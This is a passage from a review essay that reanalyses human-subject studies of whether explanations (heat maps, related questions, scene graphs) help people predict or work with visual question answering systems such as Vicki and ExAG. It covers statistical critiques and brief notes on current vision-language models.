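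The evidence for failure prediction is weaker because the paper gives no such baseline for each question. To take invented figures, if Vicki got 85% right on three of the questions and 38% right on the other four, its overall success rate would be about 58%, as in the study. A worker could notice during practice which kind of question they had, give the same guess 50 times and average about 72% without looking at the test images. The real benefit of this shortcut was probably smaller, because a small network that the researchers trained to predict Vicki's failures from the question and the image reached only 65%, although it could have learned which questions Vicki usually gets wrong. The workers therefore probably learned something about individual images, and one commented that Vicki seemed to go for the brightest colour. But it is hard to tell how much of the 13 points such learning accounts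 for.

In a 2017 variant of knowledge prediction, the researchers also tried to teach workers Vicki's habits more directly, by having them practise on montages of 4 to 16 images to which Vicki had given the same answer. The montages made the patterns easier to see, and workers guessed 68.7% of the answers during practice, compared with 49.3% for those who practised on single images. On the test, which used single images, the montage group scored only 41.6%, almost ten points below the single-image group. They had learned to spot what a group of images has in common, which didn't help with single images.

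### Adding explanations

The other half of the experiment tested whether people predict Vicki's answers better when they can see some of its internal signals. One group saw Vicki's five highest scores as unlabelled bars. A second group saw attention maps for the image and the words of the question. A third saw the Grad-CAM heat map for Vicki's top answer.

In the main condition, workers got feedback and saw explanations during both practice and the test. They did not do significantly better than workers with feedback alone, in either test or with any of the three displays. Feedback might already have taught people whatever the explanations could have told them, so the 2018 paper added a condition in which people saw explanations only during the test and never got feedback. They did no better than people who had neither explanations nor feedback. Another condition tested whether the displays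 helped people build an understanding they could later use without them. These people had explanations and feedback during practice but no explanations in the test, and they did no better than people who had practised with feedback alone.

The 2017 paper reports that workers who saw explanations did slightly worse at knowledge prediction than those who didn't. When the researchers tried the tests themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there. One worker wrote that Vicki could look at the right spot and still get the answer wrong, for no apparent reason.

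### What the displays left out

For comparison, Chandrasekaran and colleagues had simple programs do failure prediction from different kinds of information. The first two programs applied a cut-off to one number, and the others were small neural networks.

| What the program received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vicki's highest score | 60% |
| How widely Vicki's scores were spread | 60% |
| Vicki's five highest scores | 61.43% |
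| The question and the image | 65% |
| The question and the Grad-CAM map | 73.14% |
| All 1,000 of Vicki's scores | 81% |

The networks learned from about 81,000 examples and the workers from 50, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues drew no conclusions about whether people or machines are better at this task. But the table does show how much the displays could help. Always guessing "correct" gives 58.29% accuracy, and even a network with 81,000 examples did only about three points better using the five highest scores. Workers with feedback were already at about 76%, so the bars showing those scores could hardly have helped them, however carefully they read them.

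Yet Vicki's full output contained enough information to predict 81% of its successes and failures. The difference probably comes from knowing which answer each score belongs to. A network that receives all 1,000 scores in this form can identify Vicki's answer and the closest alternatives, so it can learn that Vicki is often wrong when it answers "2". The other network could not learn such patterns if it received the five highest scores without their answers, as the workers did. The remaining 995 scores might also have helped by showing how uncertain Vicki was, but the program that measured their spread reached only 60%.

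The display shown to workers left out the names, probably its most useful part, because they would have given away the solution in knowledge prediction and made failure prediction trivial.

Hiding the answer also made the heat maps less useful, because a map is meant to show why the system gave a particular answer. If Vicki answers that a man is holding a fire hydrant and the map highlights his umbrella, the user has a reason to doubt the answer. Workers who couldn't see the answer couldn't make this comparison. The Grad-CAM maps may have held some usable information, since the network that received them reached 73.14%, compared with 65% for the one that received the image. But the two networks used different image data, and there is no result for the question alone, so the maps' own contribution is unknown.

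In 2017 the researchers also suggested showing people the forecast of the network that reached 81%, but they did not test this. The forecast would warn users about likely errors without giving any reason for Vicki's answer.

### How much the null result proves

Chandrasekaran and colleagues supported their conclusion by pointing out that the 95% intervals with and without explanations overlap. That is a weak argument, because two averages can differ significantly even though their intervals overlap. If both have the standard error *s*, each interval reaches 1.96*s* to either side, so the two overlap until the averages are 3.92*s* apart. But the difference is already significant at

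$$1.96\sqrt{s^2+s^2} \approx 2.77\,s$$

The comparison of intervals therefore misses differences between 2.77*s* and 3.92*s*.

The groups were also small. In 2017, two workers did each question in each condition, so each average covers 14 workers. In 2018, 280 workers were divided among two tests with at least seven conditions each, so the average condition had at most about 20 workers. With 14 workers per group and 50 guesses per worker, chance alone could move the difference in failure prediction by about 4.5 points either way, even if all guesses were independent. The 2017 results can therefore rule out that explanations helped as much as feedback did, but not that they helped by three or four points.

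The result is also limited because the same question was used throughout. The researchers did this to make patterns easier to pick up, and it probably worked. But a person who has learned how Vicki answers "What room is this?" may still be unable to predict its answers to other questions, and real users ask many different ones. The repetition may also have put one of the explanations at a disadvantage, because a map of the important words probably helps little when the question never changes.

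Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, raised a different objection. In earlier studies, including this one, people predicted the system's output on the same items for which they saw explanations. An explanation can then reveal the answer, so a good score does not prove that they understand the system. This is a fair criticism of the main condition, but revealing the answer would have made the explanations look more helpful than they were, and they still showed no benefit. The criticism does not apply to the condition in which explanations appeared only during practice.

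Hase and Bansal kept the two sets of items apart in their own experiment, in which 32 students predicted the output of networks that classified film reviews or records of people's incomes. The students first predicted after seeing examples without explanations, then saw the same examples with explanations and predicted again. Of the five kinds of explanation, two produced a clear improvement. LIME, which lists the features that counted most for or against an output, raised accuracy on the income records by 11 points, with a margin of error of 9. The other, which shows the stored example that the network treats as most similar, raised accuracy by about 10 points when students had to predict how the output would change after an edit. The two main tables contain 20 comparisons, and one would be expected to be significant by chance. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which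 ones would help them.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) let people change a text and watch how the model's output and explanation changed. Their predictions of the model's output on new texts were only slightly better than random guesses, and explanations did not improve them. This was true even of linear models, which add up a weight for each word and which researchers generally regard as easy to understand. All these experiments used text or tables, so they do not confirm the result for heat maps over images, but they make it less likely that the result was due to something peculiar to Vicki.

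### Prediction with current models

Vicki is obsolete, and what people learned about it does not help them with a current VLM. Its failures were crude enough that a newcomer could learn some of them in ten minutes. Whether that is still possible depends on whether current models fail as regularly.

There is some evidence that models share weak spots. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures of 24 models on visual puzzles by cause. When at least five models failed a puzzle, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. The causes also depend on the kind of puzzle. For example, failures on questions about whether something is within reach were mostly errors about size and fit. If weak spots are shared, a user who has learned about one model has a head start with the next. Chandrasekaran and colleagues said in 2017 that they had seen this in informal tests with a second VQA system.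 However, the people who sorted the puzzle failures knew the correct solutions, and a user would have to recognise the pattern without them.

Vicki had to answer every question, and modern VLMs often answer even when they could object to the question. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) tested five leading models on questions that could refer to more than one thing in the image. Many responses gave a single answer even after listing several candidates. Marking up the image hardly helped, and the models handled only 18.3% of the cases properly. With a structured procedure to follow, they handled 89.4% properly. A user who knows about this problem can therefore try to prevent it, for example by telling the model to check for other candidates first.

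The main obstacle to learning from examples now is that models make fewer errors. Vicki failed on about 42% of the pairs in failure prediction, so a worker saw around 21 failures in 50 practice images. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the worker would see two or three, which is hardly enough to find a pattern. Practice would have to concentrate on cases where the model often fails, and someone would have to collect these first.

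It would be simpler to ask the model how likely it is to succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tried this with programming tasks. Most models predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve, but all of them overestimated their success rate, as untrained people had done with Vicki. Showing people a model's confidence can also raise their confidence in themselves. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions before and after seeing a model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 69% when they saw only the answer, and by a similar amount, from 62% to 70%, when they also saw the model's confidence. Their confidence in themselves rose from 67% to 78% in the first case and from 69% to 85% in the second. Vicki's bars did no measurable harm, but people in the Vicki study did not have its answers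 to become confident about.

People may also want to try a system before judging it. At a workshop described in *Trust in Vision-Language Models* (2025), participants saw a mock-up of an app with a dial for setting their trust in the model from 0 to 100. They preferred to use the model before setting the dial.

### From prediction to teamwork

Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that explanations did not measurably improve workers' predictions. They suspected, as a preliminary hypothesis, that explanations would not yet improve teamwork either. Their experiment could not test this hypothesis because the workers had no task to accomplish with Vicki. The workers could see the image themselves, and nothing depended on whether they trusted Vicki's answer.

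In a 2017 workshop talk, they named GuessWhich as the next step because a player in that game has to act on the answers. Chandrasekaran (2019), in *Towards natural human-AI interactions in vision and language*, reported evidence that people worked more effectively with a network towards a goal when they could see its explanations. A study of a guessing game published that year also found a benefit from explanations, which included related questions. In 2020, a study with 90 people returned to prediction.

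## An image-guessing game with explanations (2019)

In *Can You Explain That?*, Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) added explanations to GuessWhich and counted how often players won. They called the new game ExAG (Explanation-assisted GuessWhich). An explanation that exposes a wrong answer can keep the player from ruling out the right photograph.

### The game and its explanations

The system holds a secret photograph, drawn at random from a pool of 1,500, and the player sees it on the screen among distractors from the same pool. As in GuessWhich, the researchers picked distractors that resembled the secret photograph, so that a player would need several questions. The player types questions freely, stops whenever they like and then makes a single guess. A correct guess after *Q* questions earns

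$$P = P_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{Q} p_i$$

points, where *P*<sub>0</sub> is the number of points at the start and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the price of question *i*. A wrong guess earns nothing, and a player who has used up all their points loses too. GuessWhich players had to ask exactly nine questions. In ExAG, a player who doubts an answer can buy another one.

The network picks one of 3,000 answers and works much like the one by Teney and colleagues. One of its two kinds of attention map can shade any part of a photograph, and the other highlights whole objects that a detector has found. The player can use the maps to check whether the network attended to a part of the photograph that is relevant to the question.

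Another display lists objects and scenes that the network recognises in the photograph. To decide what goes on the list, a program gives each word *O* the score

$$S(O) = \frac{\text{dist}(O, A)}{p(O \mid I)}$$

where dist(*O*, *A*) is the distance in meaning between the word and the network's answer *A*, and *p*(*O* | *I*) is the probability that the object or scene appears in the image *I*, according to the network. A low score means that the word is close to the answer and probably fits the picture. This has a drawback. If the network wrongly answers "skateboarder", the formula favours words like "skateboard" over everything else in the picture, so the list can make a wrong answer look well supported.

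The most unusual explanation is a set of further questions and answers. A program searches the second version of the VQA dataset for five questions close in meaning to the player's question and the network's answer. It skips questions that share many words with the original, because "What is in the picture?" adds nothing to "What is in the image?". The network answers all five, and the player judges whether the answers are correct and consistent with one another. Players therefore get the kind of second question that exposed the ripe but green banana without having to think of it themselves.

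### The toilet round

Ray and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a round of five photographs. The network answers "toilet", and the fourth photograph has the most prominent toilet, so a player who saw only the answer would probably pick that one and lose. But the player also sees the network's related answers for every photograph, and those for the fifth suggest that the network detects a toilet there too, probably because it has mistaken the sink or the bathtub for one. The player therefore asks whether there is a sink before guessing, and correctly chooses the fifth photograph.

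The player learns that the network would call both photographs a toilet, though not why it confuses bathroom fittings. That is enough to show that the answer does not separate the two. Even a false answer is useful if the player knows which pictures would produce it. Without that knowledge, the player would have no reason to ask another question, since the fourth photograph fits the answer perfectly. The round is a hand-picked example, so it shows how an explanation can help but not how often it does.

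### When players paid for explanations

In the first set of games, players could decide whether to see explanations. About 60 people in six teams competed for cash, which went to the team that won the most in the time allowed. Each game had 20 photographs. Players lost one point for each question and two more if they added explanations to the answer. The explanations were attention maps for all 20 photographs, along with the list of objects and the related answers for the secret one.

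The players won 43% of 206 games. They won 47% of the 157 games in which they bought at least one explanation and 28% of the 49 in which they bought none (*p* = 0.019). They bought explanations in 61.2% of the first 103 games and 91.3% of the last 103.

The difference in wins looks large, but the players made the groups themselves by choosing when to buy explanations. Use of explanations rose over time, and going by the percentages, 40 of the 49 games without them took place in the first half, when players were still learning what to ask. Practice alone could produce the gap only if the win rate rose from about 20% in the first half to about 65% in the second. Such a large rise from practice seems unlikely, so practice probably accounts for only part of the difference.

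Another problem is that the games differ in length. A player who asks five questions has five chances to buy an explanation, while one who guesses after the first question has only one. Games with at least one explanation will therefore tend to be longer, and longer games give the player more answers to work with. Teams may also have differed in both skill and how readily they bought explanations. On the other hand, players may have bought explanations mainly when they were stuck, in which case the comparison makes explanations look less useful than they were. We can't determine from the data which of these effects was strongest.

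The growing demand for explanations shows that players thought they were worth having. Ray and colleagues stress that players chose explanations despite losing points for them, but the lost points may not have mattered much. If the prize depended on the number of wins rather than on points, losing an extra two points mattered only to a player in danger of running out. The wait was probably the greater drawback, because explanations took longer to produce than answers and the teams were playing against the clock.

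### The controlled games

For the second set of games, Ray and colleagues recruited 69 online workers in the United States, who played 1,469 games. They randomly divided the workers into groups that saw attention maps, related questions and answers, both, or no explanations. The first three groups played five games without explanations, then five with, then repeated the sequence. Some workers then played more games. Players started each game with ten points and lost one for each question.

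The researchers cut the number of photographs from 20 to five to make the game less tiring, and chose more similar photographs to keep it equally hard. It still seems to have become easier, as workers won more than 60% of games even without explanations. A random guess succeeds 20% of the time with five photographs and 5% of the time with 20. In a similar game between two copies of a model, Konyushkova and colleagues found that the number of photographs mattered far more than their similarity. The success rate fell from 83.7% with two photographs to 18.4% with four and 0.24% with eight, whereas replacing random distractors with similar ones lowered it only from 24.7% to 18.4%. The model had to find the target in every position in the line-up, a strict rule that gets harder to meet with each added photograph. Even so, the win rates in the two sets of ExAG games are not comparable.

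The table shows the percentage of controlled games won.

| Group | With explanations | Without explanations | First session only | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 66.67 | 64.92 | 62.10 | 5.52 |
| Related questions | 71.48 | 64.54 | 65.45 | 10.33 |
| Both | 69.03 | 63.25 | 63.75 | 7.88 |
| All three groups | 69.29 | 64.30 | 63.85 | 8.14 |
| All workers, including those who never saw explanations | 69.29 | 61.85 | 61.15 | 8.14 |

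Ray and colleagues report that explanations raised the win rate by 8.14 percentage points (*p* = 0.0015). Related questions helped most (*p* = 0.0019), followed by both explanations together (*p* = 0.03), while attention maps alone had no significant effect (*p* = 0.1). They see this last result as consistent with the earlier finding that heat maps did not help people predict Vicki.

The 8.14 points need careful reading. They are the difference between 69.29% and 61.15%, the win rate of all 69 workers in their first session. That figure includes the control group, which never saw explanations and so contributed nothing to the 69.29%. In the first session, when everyone was playing under the same conditions, the workers who would later see explanations already won 63.85% of their games. The gain therefore splits into two parts:

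$$69.29 - 61.15 = (69.29 - 63.85) + (63.85 - 61.15) = 5.44 + 2.70$$

The 2.70-point difference existed before anyone had seen an explanation, because the control group happened to start badly, at around 53% if the four groups were equally large. Comparing the same workers with and without explanations gives a fairer estimate of the benefit: about 5 points overall, 7 for related questions alone, and less than 2 for attention maps.

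This smaller gain is also less certain. The paper doesn't give the size of each group, but assuming equal groups and independent games, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing a difference of 5 points or more if explanations did nothing. By the same rough calculation, the 7 points for related questions could easily be luck (*p* ≈ 0.15). The ranking of the explanations is even less certain, since the gap of about 5 points between the win rates for related questions and attention maps would occur by chance about a third of the time. The study provides better evidence that explanations help modestly overall than that one kind is superior.

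Practice could also have inflated the gain a little, because each session with explanations came after one without. Ray and colleagues found no solid evidence that the control group did better in later sessions. In the attention group, however, workers won about 68% of their games in the third session, which had no explanations, slightly more than they won with attention maps. This estimate assumes that the figure for games without explanations is a simple average of two sessions.

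According to the paper, explanations also helped players win with fewer questions, because the average score rose from 5.97 to 6.52. But the score depends on wins as well. If *w* is the share of games won and *c* is the average number of points spent in a won game, then

$$\bar{P} = w\,(10 - c)$$

which gives *c* ≈ 0.59 with explanations and 0.72 without. Both values are suspiciously low, since players must have asked something to win so often. Perhaps the first question was free. In any case, the saving amounts to about an eighth of a question per won game, and roughly 85% of the rise in the score comes from winning more often.

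### Good and bad explanations

An average over all explanations may hide the help from good ones and the harm from bad ones, so Ray and colleagues collected two kinds of ratings. After every answer, and before learning whether they had won, players rated how much the explanation was helping them, from "completely confusing" to "helping a lot". Three other workers saw the secret photograph, the question, the answer and the explanation, and rated how accurate the explanation was.

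Players won significantly more games when they rated the explanations "excellent" for helpfulness, the top rating. When they gave lower ratings, they did about as well as without explanations or somewhat worse. Players did best with related questions they rated excellent, while attention maps rated excellent helped only slightly when shown alone. The sets of photographs were about equally difficult whatever the rating, so players weren't simply giving higher ratings in easier games.

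Explanations that raters judged accurate were not enough to raise the win rate, but inaccurate ones could lower it severely. Related questions were an exception, because players did substantially better with them even when raters found them only "mostly on-point". Ray and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that a wrong explanation can make a player reject a correct answer. For example, a player who is told that there is a dog in the secret photograph might abandon the right picture if the map highlights the sofa.

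However, nobody assigned good and bad explanations at random, and both ratings depend on other things that affect the result. Suppose a player asks a clever question and the answer rules out all but one photograph. They are likely to win and also to say that the explanation helped a lot, even if they barely looked at it. Hiding the outcome does not solve this, because the player can already tell that the game is going well.

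Accuracy has a similar problem. Ray and colleagues found that accurate explanations tended to accompany correct answers, with a correlation of 0.37 for related questions and 0.33 for attention maps. Some of the damage they attribute to inaccurate explanations may therefore come from wrong answers. The raters also judged whether an explanation suited the picture, not whether it was faithful to the network. In the toilet round, the related answers were useful because they revealed a mistake about the fifth photograph, but a rater looking at that photograph could reasonably have marked them as wrong.

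In games where most of the network's answers were wrong, players without explanations did much worse than when the network answered well. Players in these games did significantly better if they had received at least one explanation that the raters considered more right than wrong (*p* = 0.013). According to Ray and colleagues, explanations alerted players to doubtful answers and led them to ask follow-up questions, some of which produced a correct answer with a correct explanation. The toilet round follows this pattern.

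But requiring at least one good explanation again favours longer games. If 40% of explanations were good (an invented figure), a game with one question would meet the requirement 40% of the time and a game with three questions 78% of the time. The requirement also excludes games in which the network completely misunderstood the photograph and every explanation was bad. The games without explanations were not selected this way, so the comparison would favour explanations even if they had no effect. A fairer test would compare all games with mostly wrong answers, including those with only bad explanations, because players can't choose to receive only good ones.

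The researchers compared 40 results with those from games that had no explanations: five levels of two ratings, for all explanations together and for each of the three types. Chance alone would produce about two significant differences among them. This is another reason to treat the findings on quality as suggestions about how explanations might work. They carry less weight than the findings based on the random assignment of explanation types and the planned alternation of sessions.

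### Explaining or telling more

Even if the gain is real, it may have come from the related answers serving as extra clues about the photographs, not as explanations.

This rival account fits very well with the games in which players spent points on explanations. The related answers and the list of objects described the secret photograph the player was trying to identify. For three points, a player got an answer to their own question, answers to five others and a list of the objects the network detected. Six separate questions would have taken twice as many points. The player did not choose the five extra questions, so they were probably less useful than five well-aimed ones, but even someone with no interest in how the network worked would have had good reason to request them. Getting this extra information for fewer points could explain both the higher win rate and the growing demand.

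Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, faced the same ambiguity in a quiz game. The player sees a text word by word and tries to name its subject as early as possible, gaining ten points for a right answer and losing five for a wrong one. A computer suggests answers and can show passages from its sources as evidence. If it suggests the Congo River, a passage about the river's waterfalls explains the suggestion but also teaches the player some geography. How much the evidence helped depended on what the player already knew. Experts could overrule the computer when it was wrong, while novices answered more boldly with its help but were worse at telling good suggestions from misleading ones. In ExAG, every player has some of this expertise, because anyone can see whether a candidate photograph contains a toilet.

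The controlled games are harder to explain in this way. The player saw attention maps and related answers for all five photographs, and nothing marked which set belonged to the secret one. A program could have worked out all of this material from things already in front of the player, namely the five photographs, the question and the answer. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a general result that applies here. They write *R* for the best expected score that anyone could reach with certain information. If *X* is the model's input, *Ŷ* is its output and *Z* is an explanation computed from the two, then

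$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

An explanation only rearranges what the input and output contain, so it cannot improve the decisions of an ideal user who already has both and knows how the model tends to behave. In the controlled games, an ideal player would know which of the five photographs could lead the network to answer "toilet", so the display would be useless to them. In the games with paid explanations, the related answers came from a photograph that the player could not pick out, so even an ideal player could learn from those answers.

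Real players don't know how the network behaves. If explanations helped them in the controlled games, it was presumably by showing how the network interpreted the candidate images. That is close to what an explanation is meant to do, and it suggests that players didn't merely receive more facts about the secret photograph.

Still, players may have used the display without understanding much. If the related answers for one photograph mention a toilet and those for the other four don't, the player can match the words and guess. Workers in the Vicki experiments had to predict the network's answer, while the display in this game came close to showing it to players. A program could also ask the network the player's question about all five photographs, then cross out those whose answers differ from the one the player received. If the network always gives the same answer to the same question about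 the same photograph, the program would never cross out the secret one. This could help players more than any of the displays that Ray and colleagues tested, but few people would call it an explanation.

Related answers can also be useful as a check on the original answer. Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, turned this check into a program that works without a person. It takes the model's answer *a*<sub>0</sub> to a question about an image *v*, and a smaller model writes *k* new questions that ought to have the same answer. The first model then answers these questions, *q*<sub>1</sub> to *q<sub>k</sub>*, and the program computes the share of matching answers:

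$$c = \frac{\text{number of questions } q_i \text{ for which } f(q_i, v) = a_0}{k}$$

*f* stands for the model that answers the questions. The higher this share, the more often the original answer was right. This was true of ordinary questions, questions that require outside knowledge and, to a lesser extent, questions written to fool a model. The smaller model was supposed to rephrase the original question. Many of its questions differed slightly in meaning from the original, much like the related questions in ExAG, but the method still worked.

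Agreement among answers was most needed where the model's confidence was a poor guide. When Khan and Fu removed the 40% of ordinary questions on which one model was least confident, it answered the rest almost perfectly. On the two harder kinds of question, it still got about 40% wrong after they removed the least confident half. Related answers can therefore help a person judge whether to believe the network, which supports Ray and colleagues' interpretation. However, the models were small even for 2024, and the approach fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, as leading models did with "grito".

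If ExAG players had come to understand the network, they should have kept some of the benefit when the explanations disappeared. The group with related questions apparently did not. It won 65.45% of its games in the first session and, assuming again that the two sessions count equally, about 64% in the third, after playing five games with explanations. A session may have contained fewer than 100 games per group, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. Still, the players seem more likely to have used the display while they had it than to have built a lasting mental model. This matches the Vicki experiments, in which people who had practised with explanations did no better once the explanations were gone.

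A control group could have shown how much depended on the content of the explanations. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Heat maps over the words of a review raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and maps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Without the random maps, the researchers might have credited the whole improvement to the information the real maps gave about the model. In ExAG, one group could have seen five unrelated questions and answers for each photograph, and another could have seen the network's answer to the player's own question for all five photographs. If unrelated answers had helped as much as related ones, players would have been benefiting from extra detail or from looking at the photographs longer. If the plain list of answers had helped as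 much as the explanations, players would have needed to know only what the network would answer, not why.

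## Five explanation conditions and an attention map users can edit (2020)

In ExAG, people used the system's answers to find a photograph. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), Alipour, Schulze and colleagues gave people the simpler task from the Vicki experiments, predicting whether the system would answer correctly. Two of the researchers had worked on ExAG, and the study reused one of its attention maps. They added explanations that drew on human descriptions of the image, and an attention map that users could redraw to see whether the answer changed.

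### The prediction test

The 90 participants formed six groups of 15. In each trial, a participant saw an image and a question, predicted whether the system would answer correctly and stated how confident they were in this prediction. Only then did they see the right answer, the system's five highest-scoring answers with their probabilities, and a figure for its overall confidence. This figure was based on the normalised entropy of the probabilities,

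$$H = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of answer *i* and *N* is the number of possible answers, here 3,000. *H* is 0 if the network puts everything on one answer and 1 if it treats all answers as equally likely.

The researchers randomly selected 3,969 image-question pairs, using photographs that appear in both the VQA dataset and Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labelled and described the contents of each picture. They excluded yes/no and counting questions to concentrate on less obvious answers. Had counting questions been included, anyone who had learned that such systems miscount could have predicted many failures without an explanation.

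The control group never saw explanations. The other groups alternated between blocks of five trials with explanations and blocks of five without. Everyone had an hour to do as many as they could, so people with more to look at completed fewer trials.

| Group | What participants saw besides image and question | Trials | Trials per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 4,124 | 275 |
| Spatial attention | A heat map | 1,826 | 122 |
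| Active attention | A heat map they could redraw | 1,021 | 68 |
| Object attention | A map of whole objects | 1,435 | 96 |
| Semantic | Boxes, a scene graph and text | 1,261 | 84 |
| All explanations | Everything above | 846 | 56 |

### How the researchers made the explanations

The answering network divides the image into a 14-by-14 grid and gives each cell a weight that depends on the question. The spatial attention map shows these weights.

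For the object attention map from ExAG, the researchers used a version of the network with a different image encoder, which finds objects and traces their outlines. The network that answered the questions kept its original encoder, so it may have attended to something other than what the map shows. An explanation like this can still be useful, even if it doesn't faithfully show how the answering network worked.

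The semantic group saw three displays. The first put boxes around the five objects with the highest average attention. The second was a scene graph, a diagram that links objects by phrases such as "man holding racket". It included only objects that received enough attention, and participants could select one to see its box in the image. The third showed descriptions of the most attended regions, keeping only the descriptions that best matched the system's answer.

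All the boxes, links and descriptions came from Visual Genome's human annotators. The network's attention only influenced which ones appeared. A deployed system would not have this material, because users' photographs are not annotated in advance.

A present-day VLM could write the descriptions itself, but they might repeat its mistakes. If a system mistook a horse for a cow, a human-written description would still mention a horse, which hides the confusion. The system's own description would probably mention a cow, and a user who can see the picture would notice the mistake. For a user who cannot see it, the false description would make the false answer more convincing. The results for the semantic group therefore do not show how well machine-written descriptions would work.

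### Redrawing the map

Participants in the active attention group first saw the ordinary heat map and predicted whether the system would be right. After learning the result, they drew a new map over the image to try to correct the answer if it was wrong, or change it if it was right. The network then answered again using the drawing, and participants also predicted whether this second answer would be right.

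Alipour (2022), in *Attention-based and Causal Explanations in Computer Vision*, gives the calculation. If *φ<sub>w,h</sub>* is the list of numbers that describes the cell in column *w* and row *h*, and *α<sub>w,h</sub>* is the weight the participant drew there, the rest of the network receives

$$x = \sum_{w}\sum_{h} \alpha_{w,h}\,\varphi_{w,h}$$

The network computes its usual weighted sum, but with the participant's hand-drawn weights in place of its own. Suppose it answers that a red soda can in front of a white wall is white, and the map shows most of the weight on the wall. If the participant moves all the weight to the can and the answer becomes "red", the misplaced weights caused the error. If the answer is still "white", the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in a tendency to answer "white" to questions about colour. An ordinary heat map cannot separate these cases, because it doesn't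 show what the network would have answered with different weights.

In *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021) later edited the photograph instead. A program erased one part of the picture that had received a lot of attention and one that had received little, then filled the gaps to match the background. In one example, removing the racket from a picture of a tennis player changed the system's answer from "tennis" to "baseball". People who had seen such edits became better at predicting when the answer would change. They learned even more about the system from real photographs that called for a different answer, but finding suitable ones takes more work than erasing objects automatically.

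### Better at expecting errors

The groups with explanations predicted more accurately overall than the control group (*p* = 0.0001). This gain came from the questions the system got wrong (*p* < 0.0001). On questions it got right, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.061), and Alipour writes that the groups with explanations did not reach the control group's accuracy there. Of the explanations, object attention helped most.

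A fairly small effect could produce these *p*-values. If the test compared all control-group trials with all trials in the other groups, and people were right about two thirds of the time, an overall difference of roughly four percentage points would give *p* = 0.0001.

People who saw explanations may also have simply become more suspicious. Someone who predicts failure more often will catch more errors and misjudge more right answers, without getting any better at telling them apart. If *h* and *f* are again the shares of the system's right and wrong answers that people predict correctly, and the system is right on a share *s* of the questions, people's overall accuracy is

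$$s\,h + (1-s)\,f$$

Suppose one group has *h* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.4, while a more suspicious group has *h* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.5. If the system is right 40% of the time, the suspicious group scores higher, at 58% compared with 56%. If the system is right 60% of the time, the suspicious group scores lower, at 62% compared with 64%. Suspicion alone can therefore raise overall accuracy, but only if the system is wrong on more than half of the questions. The researchers left out yes/no questions, where even a guess is often right, and this probably brought the system closer to that point.

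Alipour offers another reason for the control group's good results on right answers. Its members did far more trials, all with feedback, and may have understood the system well by the end. In the early trials, the groups with explanations were more accurate on both right and wrong answers, which suspicion alone can't explain. If this holds up, the explanations mainly helped participants while they were new to the system.

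Each participant alternated between blocks with and without explanations, and their predictions improved more in the blocks with explanations. Alipour and colleagues conclude that explanations gave participants a better mental model, but a better mental model should also have helped in the blocks without explanations. Participants may instead have become better at reading the displays. That would match the Vicki and ExAG results, where people who had practised with explanations showed no clear benefit once the explanations were removed.

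### Ten thousand trials from ninety people

The researchers used a chi-squared test, which treats each of the 10,513 trials as independent. But trials by the same person tend to be similar, as with the games in GuessWhich. The control group's 4,124 trials came from only 15 people, so a few very skilled or careless people could shift its average.

Suppose the true accuracy of individual participants varies around the average with a standard deviation of *σ* percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the 15 people in the control group and the 75 others is then about

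$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{15} + \frac{\sigma^2}{75} + 1^2}$$

where the last term is the chance variation from the individual trials, about one point. If *σ* is 5, the standard error is 1.7 points, and a difference of four points gives *p* ≈ 0.02. If *σ* is 10, it is 3 points, and the same difference gives *p* ≈ 0.18. The overall result could thus be anything from fairly solid to unconvincing, depending on how much people differ.

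The effect on wrong answers was probably larger. If the system was wrong in half of the trials, the difference in those trials must have been at least five or six points to give a *p*-value below 0.0001. But people probably differ more in how many errors they expect than in overall accuracy, because some are naturally more suspicious. This finding is the better supported of the two, though the reported *p*-value still overstates how certain it is.

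Pooling the trials also gives fast participants more influence than slow ones, because everyone worked for an hour and faster participants completed more trials. Comparing one average per person would avoid both problems.

### Why Vicki's explanations had shown no benefit

Different statistical methods may partly explain the contrast with the null result of 2018. Chandrasekaran and colleagues averaged across people and estimated their margins of error by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing random samples from the data and recalculating the average. With groups of about the same size, they would have needed a larger effect to call it significant.

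Participants in the 2020 study also saw a wide variety of questions, while each worker in the Vicki study got only one. Earlier trials in the 2020 study were therefore a less useful guide to the next one, so an explanation could add more.

The explanations themselves may have revealed more about the system's answer than Vicki's did. The only words in Vicki's displays were those of the question, while the semantic group read descriptions chosen to match the system's answer. If the question is what a man is eating and the text mentions a sandwich, the participant can guess that the system answered "sandwich" and check this against the picture.

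*Multimodal Explanations* (2018) reports a benefit in a test where written reasons could reveal the system's answer in much the same way. People saw the image, the question and the correct answer, and guessed whether the system had also answered correctly. They did better with explanations than without. If the correct answer is "badminton" and the explanation mentions a tennis racket, the system probably got it wrong. An explanation can legitimately expose an error this way, but people wouldn't need it to in ordinary use, where the system shows its answer.

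Hints of this kind cannot be the only reason, because the groups that saw only attention maps also had higher overall accuracy than the control group. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

### More confidence and more information

Participants who could redraw the map were more confident in their first predictions than the other groups with explanations, but less accurate. For these predictions, they saw the same kind of map as the spatial attention group, so the main difference was their experience of redrawing it in earlier trials. That experience may have given them a false sense of understanding. But redrawing also took time, and they completed only about half as many trials, so they had less practice.

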